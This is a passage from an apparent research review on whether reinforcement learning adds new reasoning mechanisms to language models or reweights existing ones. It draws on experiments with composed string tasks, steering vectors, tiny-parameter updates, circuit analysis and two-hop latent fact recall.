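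So (a) is too strong as a general account of reinforcement learning, since training can make execution much more reliable. Its defenders could say that an operation with a 30% success rate is not yet a primitive. They could also break the operation into smaller steps. For example, another of Wang and colleagues' systems encodes movements along a line, and one of its problems is FWD(ad) + BACK(ef). To solve it, a model has to convert "ad" to 3 and "ef" to 33 from base 7, subtract to get −30, and convert the result back to BACK(ec). The experiment counts this as one operation, but the model can write it out as several steps, so a higher success rate could come from choosing those steps better.

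Whether a gain counts as selection or execution therefore depends partly on what the experimenter calls a step. To test (a) properly, researchers would have to define the primitives before training and measure how well the model performs them on the inputs that occur inside composed solutions. Wang and colleagues' separate tests of each step come close, but their steps are still fairly large.

### Must a model see examples of composition first?

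Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models on chained problems, where the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. Both of their starting models could solve the separate parts, but only one had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved that model but did not improve the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no compositions before reinforcement learning.

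Qu (2026) suggests in *Primitives and Paths* that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how often a model already produces a complete correct solution. Qu's task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. Each problem requires two to four operations, and the model earns a reward only if the whole solution is correct.

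Qu fine-tuned three small models until each performed both operations almost perfectly. Some copies then received 100 or 300 examples of compositions. The table shows accuracy on new compositions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Composition examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
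| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without composition examples, none of the models found a correct solution in 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Both Qwen models stayed at zero after reinforcement learning, so knowing the primitives perfectly was not enough. Gemma improved despite also starting at zero, and Qu found the likely reason in its training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which apparently gave training some correct solutions to reinforce.

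This fits (b), but training that builds a new mechanism would need rewards just as much.

Qu also tested models that had learned only the first operation. After 300 composition examples, they solved at most 0.5% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%. They still almost always failed to perform the second operation alone, though they could evidently use it inside a composition. Testing skills in isolation can therefore miss a skill that a model has.

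Different starting chances of success could explain much of the disagreement between Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. About 57% of groups of eight contain a success when each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, but fewer than 1% do when the chance is 0.1%. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, and it could already solve many pairs given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to chains of three to five parts.

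But a lack of rewards can't fully explain the failed run, because a model that guesses among the 11 possible answers still earns a reward about 9% of the time. As in the parity problem, though, such rewards leave every task-advantage ratio close to 1. Learning depends on how often the model reaches the correct answer by a correct route, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' accuracy figures don't separate these solutions from lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning on two-part chains, starting from a model that has seen none, would be a better test of whether the two results conflict.

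A model's starting success rate isn't enough to determine how much it gains from reinforcement learning either. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (first released as *From Atomic to Composite*) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about invented biographies. Combined questions required two skills, recalling memorized facts and using facts from the prompt. After fine-tuning on each skill separately, the model answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly, and reinforcement learning nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that reached a similar starting accuracy through fine-tuning on a small set of combined questions gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning.

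Full fine-tuning on combined questions produced 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", but only 18% on chains that contained a relation the training questions had never used. The model had apparently memorized patterns instead of learning to combine the two skills. Seeding therefore seems to help if it leads the model to combine the skills, but it can be useless if it teaches shortcuts.

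Reinforcement learning also changed the type and timing of the remaining errors. Before it, 86% of the errors in the model with separate skills involved facts from the prompt, and the first error came on average 18.5% of the way through the solution. Afterward, 70% involved memorized facts, and the first error came 71.8% of the way through. Models learn to answer questions from the prompt almost perfectly when that is all they have to do, so the early errors were probably failures to switch between the prompt and memory. This change again fits (a) better than a general improvement in execution.

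Kong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the string task. Reinforcement learning worked best when the earlier fine-tuning covered all the functions but used different compositions. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on new three-step problems was 55% when the fine-tuning data included every function and 36% when four were missing.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the most negative results. The models see pairs of colored grids and have to write a program, using functions from a set of 119 basic ones, that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. When models had been fine-tuned on one-function programs, reinforcement learning produced no correct two-function programs. Fine-tuning on 250 examples that needed two functions raised pass@64 on such problems from 0% to 33.6%.

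Those examples had to be irreducible, meaning that no shorter program could do the same job. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is reducible because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees, which is one of the basic functions. An eight-billion-parameter model reached a pass@64 of 18.3% with carefully selected irreducible examples, compared with 0.6% with reducible ones. Subsequent reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by only 2.1 points and did not help with programs of three or four functions.

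A computer runs these programs, so the model doesn't have to execute the functions or read back their results. The task tests almost nothing but selection, and reinforcement learning improved performance very little. Selection is harder here than in the string task, however, because the prompt doesn't name the functions, so the model has to infer two operations from their combined effect. This result is compatible with (b), but it shows that the change can be hard to find even if only selection has to change.

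Models can usually chain ordinary mathematics problems to some extent already, so seeding matters less there. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into harder ones and compares training on these with ordinary reinforcement learning. A four-billion-parameter model trained on combinations of two problems solved 69.4% of combinations of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

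### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

Qu's zero-success models raise the broader question of whether reinforcement learning ever lets a model do something it couldn't already do with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

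Training even seemed to reduce the range of problems a model could solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. Its pass@1 is 6%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

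Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. For only two problems, they also calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write similar solutions. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practiced at the time, added no fundamentally new reasoning patterns. The stricter comparison by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, is evidence against this conclusion.

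Yuan and colleagues object that such tests use problems on which the base model already does well, so training puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. In their own tests, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

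The biography experiments in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* show the same split on a single set of questions. The gain from reinforcement learning persisted at 512 attempts for the model that had learned the two skills separately, but had almost vanished by 32 attempts for the model fine-tuned on combined questions. Whether the curves meet therefore depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning as well as on the difficulty of the problems.

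Neither outcome distinguishes between (a), (b) and (c). Even if the base model catches up, the trained model may have acquired a new computation that reliably picks the right steps. If the gap persists, training may still have only adjusted existing preferences, as in the ten-step problem from the first section.

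## What changes inside a model when it learns to reason in steps?

Some researchers examine the networks themselves, because accuracy figures can't show whether reinforcement learning adds mechanisms. Small networks trained from scratch on simple tasks show what the weights must contain before written steps help. Comparisons of large models before and after further training give some evidence of how much of that the models had already learned in pretraining.

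### How two layers work through a list

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to go through a list and update a running result. Each step computes *s*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the next item on the list, *s*ₜ₋₁ is the previous result and *F* is the update rule. One task was parity, where *F* adds the next bit modulo 2. In another, *F* multiplies the previous result by the next number and adds 1, modulo 11. A third was to copy the list. The prompt contains the list followed by an end marker, and the model then writes every *s*ₜ in turn.

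The networks had two layers with one attention head each. In each layer, a feedforward part follows the attention part and processes each position separately. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. The list fills positions 1 to 4, the end marker is at position 5, and the first two results are at positions 6 and 7. The network writes the third result in four stages.

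1. *First attention head.* It finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. *First feedforward part.* It subtracts this from the position of the latest token, 7, and adds 1. The answer is 3, so the third item on the list comes next.
3. *Second attention head.* It goes to position 3 and retrieves the bit there, which is 1.
4. *Second feedforward part.* It adds this bit to the latest result, also 1, and gets 0 modulo 2.

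Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an "iteration head", although it uses two heads. The previous result is always the latest token, and each token's own information passes up through the layers, so the network doesn't have to search for that result and can read it back with almost no extra computation in this task. The attention heads track the network's position in the list, the same simple kind of step selection that the card-shuffling problem needs. The last feedforward part executes the step.

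Training produced this pattern. The first head attended to the end marker and the second to the next item. This hardly changed with the bits in the list. When the researchers forced the heads to follow the ideal pattern exactly, accuracy remained perfect. When they blocked either head from attending to its target, accuracy fell almost to chance.

They also showed that a network can learn a new rule while keeping its mechanism for tracking its place. When they retrained only the second feedforward part of a network that had learned to copy, it reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. In another experiment, networks needed about 1,000 passes to learn parity from scratch, but fewer than 30 if they had first spent 200 passes on the modulo 11 task.

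Cabannes and colleagues infer that code and mathematics in the pretraining data may give large models similar circuits that they can reuse for many tasks. This would favor (b), the claim that reinforcement learning changes only step selection, because the circuits for using written results would already exist before reinforcement learning. But the experiment shows only that such reuse is possible in a tiny network with a rigid format.

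Not every network learned an iteration head, either, and several mechanisms can let a model work from its own written steps. The subtraction in stage 2 is difficult for networks with small activation vectors. Some of these networks avoided it by using the first head to copy each item's left neighbor, so the second head had to find only every other position. On parity, even one-layer networks could learn to write correct chains through some other mechanism.

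### Looking up one fact, then another

The running result is easy to find when it is always the latest token and the rule never changes. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose second step differs from the first. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts that linked 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Some questions combined two facts, like the earlier example of the profession of John's mother. One version of the network had to name the profession immediately, while the other wrote the mother's name first.

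The training data included some facts on their own but never in a two-fact question. The network never learned to combine these facts without the written step, even after millions of training steps. With the written step, it answered many questions that combined them correctly, and it became nearly perfect on the more familiar combinations within about 4,000 training steps.

To trace the computation, Yao and colleagues replaced individual activations with ones from a different question and checked whether the output changed. In the first pass, the lower layers look up the mother's name, and the upper layers only carry it to the output. In the second pass, the network combines the written name with the relation "profession". As read-back requires, the written name has replaced the original input, so "John" and "mother" no longer matter.

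The network can therefore use the same layers for both lookups. When it must answer in one pass, it doesn't find the mother's name until layer 5, which leaves only the later layers for the second lookup.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found a similar benefit from written steps on a sorting task. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations was 92% with written steps and 18% without them. On one of the paper's other tasks, models failed to generalize with or without written steps.

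All these networks started from random weights and learned from correct written solutions. They show that composing skills through chain of thought needs a mechanism in the weights, but a large language model may well have one before reinforcement learning starts.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff and colleagues tested this by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights. They studied nine pairs, each a base model and a trained version of it. Four of the trained models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Another four learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, through supervised fine-tuning. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

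The method has three stages.

1. *Find categories of behavior.* The researchers averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence it wrote. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that finds recurring patterns in activations, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. The aim was to capture operations such as checking a result, setting a subgoal or backtracking.
2. *Fit a steering vector for each category.* A steering vector is a list of numbers that one adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. The base model processed the trained model's solutions, and the researchers noted where the two models preferred different next tokens. At those points, they adjusted the vector for the current category until adding it made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply the vector.
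3. *Combine the two models.* The base model writes a new solution while the trained model processes the same text. Where their preferred tokens differ, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then chooses the token.

The hybrid's score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that it closes. The table gives results for five pairs on MATH-500.

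| Base model | Trained model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Trained accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
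| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The last three rows are the best comparison because they share a base model and have gaps of similar size. Across three mathematics benchmarks, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. The 11% figure matches their detailed results only if it includes QwQ, and the four models trained purely by imitation average about 8.5%.

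The 76% also depends heavily on easy problems and small models. On GSM8K, the hybrids based on the two largest models trained with reinforcement learning closed 88% and 94% of the gap. On the two harder benchmarks, the same hybrids closed 49% to 60%, leaving about half of the improvement unexplained.

The vectors seem to carry specific behaviors. In tests on two of the pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the model worse than the unmodified base. For the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens. A few vectors applied so rarely could hardly supply the arithmetic, so the base model must be executing most of the steps itself. This is good evidence for (a), the claim that training does not change the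 primitives.

It is much weaker evidence for (c), the claim that even the computation behind step selection already exists. The trained model still has to run at every token, as in the token-substitution experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, but here it decides whether to steer and in which direction. If reinforcement learning had built an entirely new circuit for recognizing a dead end, the hybrid would be using that circuit. A stricter experiment would make these decisions using only the base model's activations.

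A smaller problem is that Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's tokens, rather than finding them already at work in the base model. A successful vector shows that the base model's later layers respond to a certain push, but not whether the base model ever produces that push itself. The low scores for imitation may mean that imitation changes the mechanisms themselves, as Venhoff and colleagues conclude, or that their method failed to find good vectors, which they acknowledge is possible.

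### A signal that the base model ignores

Backtracking is a good test case because base models rarely do it and reasoning models do it often. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Both models processed the same solutions. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations at points shortly before the solution backtracked, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average activation over all the solutions. The difference is a steering vector for whatever distinguishes those points.

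Adding the base model's vector to the trained model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The vector worked about as well as one from the trained model's own activations, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried.

The base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, but doesn't act on it. The vector doesn't work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait", so the trained model must have some further computation that turns the signal into a decision to backtrack. Training either built this computation or strengthened one that was too weak to have a visible effect. The second possibility would fit (c), though strengthening a computation that weak differs little from building a new one.

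Ward and colleagues studied only one trained model, and it had learned by imitation, which may change a model more than reinforcement learning does. The signal also appears in many places where the model doesn't backtrack and is sometimes absent where it does. Adding random noise also made the trained model write "wait" somewhat more often.

### Training a single vector

A more direct approach is to freeze the base model and use reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. The same vector is added at every position of every problem, so it cannot contain a rule such as "if the problem asks for a proof, work backward". Unlike the hybrid, this setup also has no trained model running alongside to make the decisions, so any behavior that depends on the problem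 has to come from the frozen weights.

In earlier work, Sinii and colleagues matched full fine-tuning by training one vector for each layer. Training a vector at only one layer still gave a large part of the improvement on six mathematics benchmarks, and this held for many layers. This is some of the best evidence for (c), because the gain comes from reinforcement learning and the update leaves little room for a new selector.

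Some of the improvement comes from the word that opens the answer. In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No layers follow it, so it can only act directly on the probabilities of output tokens, and it mainly made the model start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unmodified base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The fixed opening word "Alright" had a similar effect in the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues. In Llama, the favored opening was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped much less.

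One layer earlier, the vector affected more than the first word. It made the Qwen model more likely to choose words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop it from concluding too soon. It also made line breaks and comment markers that often come before a block of mathematics more likely. Both effects change what the model does next, so they belong to step selection.

The researchers then tested which parts of the final layer this vector affects by inserting it after the attention step, where it could not affect that layer's attention. More than half of the gain remained, and a new vector trained for that point did as well as the original. So a change in the final layer can improve the model without changing which earlier tokens that layer attends to. This fits (b), although read-back could still change in lower layers, which contain most of the model's attention heads.

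Vectors trained on one model can also improve a related model, but not always. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the benefit of that version's own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the ordinary instruction-tuned 7B model worse. A trained vector appears to depend on mechanisms in its original model that related models only partly share.

### What 13 numbers can specify

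Even one steering vector contains thousands of numbers. The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues uses a far smaller update, which changes each weight matrix *W* as follows:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the two directions in which *W* has its strongest effect. The *P* matrices are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers *v*, and weight matrices in the same group share these numbers. Each number controls how much of a random mixture of existing directions to add, so training cannot add an arbitrary new connection.

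On GSM8K, training 120 numbers instead of 13 raised accuracy from 91% to 95% with reinforcement learning, but only from 83% to 84% with supervised fine-tuning. Training even a single number raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The next table shows reinforcement learning results on harder benchmarks. Its accuracies for no training and full training come from earlier work.

| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
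|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 25.7% | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 27.1% | 16.0% | 54.5% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 37.1% | 16.7% | 57.5% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 38.6% | 20.0% | 62.5% |

The 13-number update takes up 26 bytes, which is enough to shift a general tendency of the existing network, such as how long its answers are or whether it continues after the first result, but far too few to list which method suits which kind of problem. Where the small update works, the base model must therefore already connect problems with suitable methods, at least weakly. Morris and colleagues similarly propose that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change.

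A small update can still change the model's behavior a lot, because it can activate a large circuit that the model rarely used. But an update of 13 numbers isn't always enough. On Minerva, it produced only 1.4 of the 12.9 points that full training gained, while an update of 196 numbers, which takes up only 392 bytes, produced 11.4.

The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result may therefore reflect how well pretraining had prepared Qwen for these benchmarks more than how reinforcement learning works in general.

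Morris and colleagues explain why supervised fine-tuning does worse with so few numbers by comparing how much information the two methods provide. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of a written solution, including many that are irrelevant to its correctness. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt provides at most one bit. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each, and three passes through the data, so the rewards provided at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. This is far smaller than the model but more than 400 times the size of the 13-number update. The limit on information therefore doesn't rule out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which can change every weight, builds a small new circuit.

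### Attention heads that become important

*Thinking Sparks!* compares models' circuits before and after less restricted training. It finds each circuit by estimating how much each connection in the network contributes to a chosen output and keeping the most important ones. It calls an attention head "emergent" if the head belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. The term is a little misleading, since a transformer has a fixed number of heads and training can only change what they do.

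In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, many heads emerged during supervised fine-tuning, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most remained until the end. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a few heads emerged at a time, and many dropped out again as the reward rose and fell, leaving a small final set. The paper concludes that GRPO mostly optimizes existing pathways, which is closer to the selection view than the term "emergent heads" might suggest. In a small Llama model, though, GRPO activated many more heads after the first 500 steps. The paper suggests that this happened because Llama started with weaker mathematical skills and had more to learn.

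Removing the emergent heads shows how much a model relies on them, and the results vary. After supervised fine-tuning, removing about ten of them reduced accuracy sharply on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, removing such heads lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%. An AIME has only 30 problems, so the increase amounts to four problems, but it doesn't suggest that those heads were essential.

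In the more telling GRPO experiment, the researchers went back to the baseline model and halved the activations of the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of training on GSM8K. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while accuracy on MATH rose from 56% to 63%. If changing a head's activations affects accuracy before training, that head was already doing something. Training made it prominent enough to enter the circuit, but that doesn't mean training created its function.

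Another reason for caution is that the researchers constructed the circuits by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "To determine" and "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the emergent heads may therefore reflect a writing style instead of a reasoning operation. The experiments with "To" and "Alright" suggest that the two can be hard to separate, because an opening phrase can influence how the model solves the rest of the problem.

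Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured connections in a similar way, but across the whole network. They compared three models before and after training with GRPO or PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Training mostly made the connections stronger and spread their importance more evenly. In DeepSeek-Math, average connection strength rose by about 19% on MATH problems at one setting, but fell slightly on a set of college problems at three of four settings. A fourth model, trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, showed no consistent change.

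We would expect stronger connections if training reweights existing mechanisms. But an average over the whole network could hide a small new circuit. Zhang and colleagues also measured only problems that both models solved, so they could not observe whatever lets the trained model solve problems that the other model did not.

### How much of the old circuit survives

If reinforcement learning reuses existing mechanisms, the circuits before and after training should overlap. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it to answer science questions. They identified each circuit by searching for attention heads that were enough to reproduce the model's answers. The base model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's total. About 68% of these were also in the circuit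 after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

These percentages need a baseline, because circuits this large overlap by chance. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 heads, or 51.4% of the network, so a random set of that size would include about 51% of the base circuit. For the supervised model, with about 265 heads, chance overlap would be 46%. The measured overlap therefore exceeded chance by about 17 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but by only 6 after supervised fine-tuning. It would also help to know how much two searches of the same model overlap, because if the search finds somewhat different heads each time, both measured overlaps are too low.

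Unusually, the reinforcement learning in this comparison started from the supervised model, not the base model, so some heads must have left the circuit during supervised fine-tuning and returned during reinforcement learning. In a separate pair of runs, the share of base heads in the circuit fell from 63.5% to 59.0% between the first and second rounds of supervised fine-tuning, but rose from 69.8% to 72.5% with reinforcement learning. This suggests reinforcement learning can restore old computations, but the figures don't show what it would do if applied directly to a base model.

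The model trained with reinforcement learning shared more of the base model's circuit than the supervised model did, but its output probabilities also differed more from the base model's. This fits the earlier point that behavior and mechanism can change by different amounts.

The study is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about written steps, because the model had no need to write intermediate results or read them back. The task was multiple choice, and the researchers scored it by the probability the model gave each option. The heads in these circuits may therefore have little to do with composition.

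Even on a suitable task, a high overlap would not prove that training had added nothing, because a head can stay in the circuit but attend to different tokens than before. A different head can also take over the same function, which lowers the overlap without changing the computation. And a new selector might be very small. In the networks that Cabannes and colleagues trained, two heads were enough to keep track of a whole list, whereas the science model's circuit after reinforcement learning contained about 94 heads that were not in the base circuit.

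Measuring overlap between attention heads also fails to detect changes in the feedforward parts. Cabannes and colleagues retrained a copying network to compute parity without changing either of its attention heads. Comparing the heads before and after would have shown 100% overlap, although the network had learned a new primitive.

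## How well do models compose without writing anything down?

To name the profession of John's mother in one forward pass, the network that Yao and colleagues trained had to identify his mother and then look up her profession. The first lookup left few layers for the second. Large pretrained models have the same problem because a forward pass goes through the layers only once, from bottom to top.

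To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon its bridge entity. Suppose the model identifies Lennon at layer 12, but the weights that encode the marriage are in layer 8. The second lookup fails because the forward pass has already gone through layer 8, even though the weights store both facts. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, the next forward pass starts at the first layer and reaches layer 8 with the name available.

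Balesni, Korbak and Evans point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that if each fact sat in one random layer, the first of two facts would come in an earlier layer than the second only about half the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in the right order one time in six. A model can improve these odds by storing each fact in several layers, but that takes up more of its weights, whereas a model that writes down its steps needs only one copy of each fact.

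### Two lookups in one pass

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence of lookups in six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own.

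To find out what a model had computed by a given layer, the researchers copied one token's activations into a different prompt. The second prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor", and ends with a placeholder. If the model describes John Lennon when the copied activations replace the placeholder's, the copied activations must have contained information about Lennon.

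The bridge entity appeared in 41–78% of cases, mostly in the early layers, at the last token of its description (the end of "Imagine"). The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. The table shows the average layer at which each first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question answered wrongly | Final answer, question answered correctly |
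|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later when the model answered wrongly. This would be expected if the second lookup sometimes comes too late, but most of the differences are small and two models show the reverse. Lateness also can't explain every failure, because in 33–65% of the wrongly answered questions, the correct answer was detectable at the end of the prompt and the model still wrote something else.

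Biran and colleagues then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so the information went through some layers twice, much as it would after a written step. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions. This is an upper limit, because a question counted as a success if any one of the almost 500 such pairs of layers in a 32-layer model worked. Still, it suggests that many failures come from too little usable depth rather than missing knowledge.

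### Facts that no document contains

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without combining two facts. It may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because its training data stated that she was married to the performer of "Imagine", or because it associates her with the song. Biran and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by leaving out parts of the question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they excluded the question for that model.

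These filters can't detect when a model has memorized the answer to the complete question. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sohee Yang and others, which found that memorized answers explain much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions. Searching an entire pretraining corpus for such answers is very difficult, so Balesni and colleagues used invented facts instead.

They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of fictional facts about marriages and birthplaces. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks for the city where the first person's spouse was born. It was answered both directly and with the spouse's name written first, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw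 only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop question.

All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote the spouse's name first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The two models that allowed a closer check assigned hardly more probability to the correct city than to a city from a different question.

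Next, Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions, but the model still failed. It also failed when they added a training target that pushed layer 10 to represent the spouse's name. If storage order were the only problem, even the ordinary version should have got about half of the questions right.

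Models could combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language, even though no document could have stated the answer. Models can therefore compose facts latently, but this depends on how they learned the facts.

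### The right layer but the wrong form

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes an explanation for this pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts and a large set of two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the network saw those facts only on their own. After long training, it could use such a fact as the first hop but never as the second. The question about Kevin fits this result, since its first hop is the newly learned fact and its second is the fact from pretraining.

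The difference comes from what the upper layers learn. Suppose Mary is a doctor. When the network trains on this fact alone, the lower layers already find "doctor", and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question about the profession of John's mother, the upper layers receive an internal representation of Mary and have to find "doctor" themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that served as second hops in training.

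Two tests by Zhang and colleagues support this account. For single facts, a fixed linear formula applied to the network's activations at layer 5 predicted its final activations almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing very little. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, which they presented as activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

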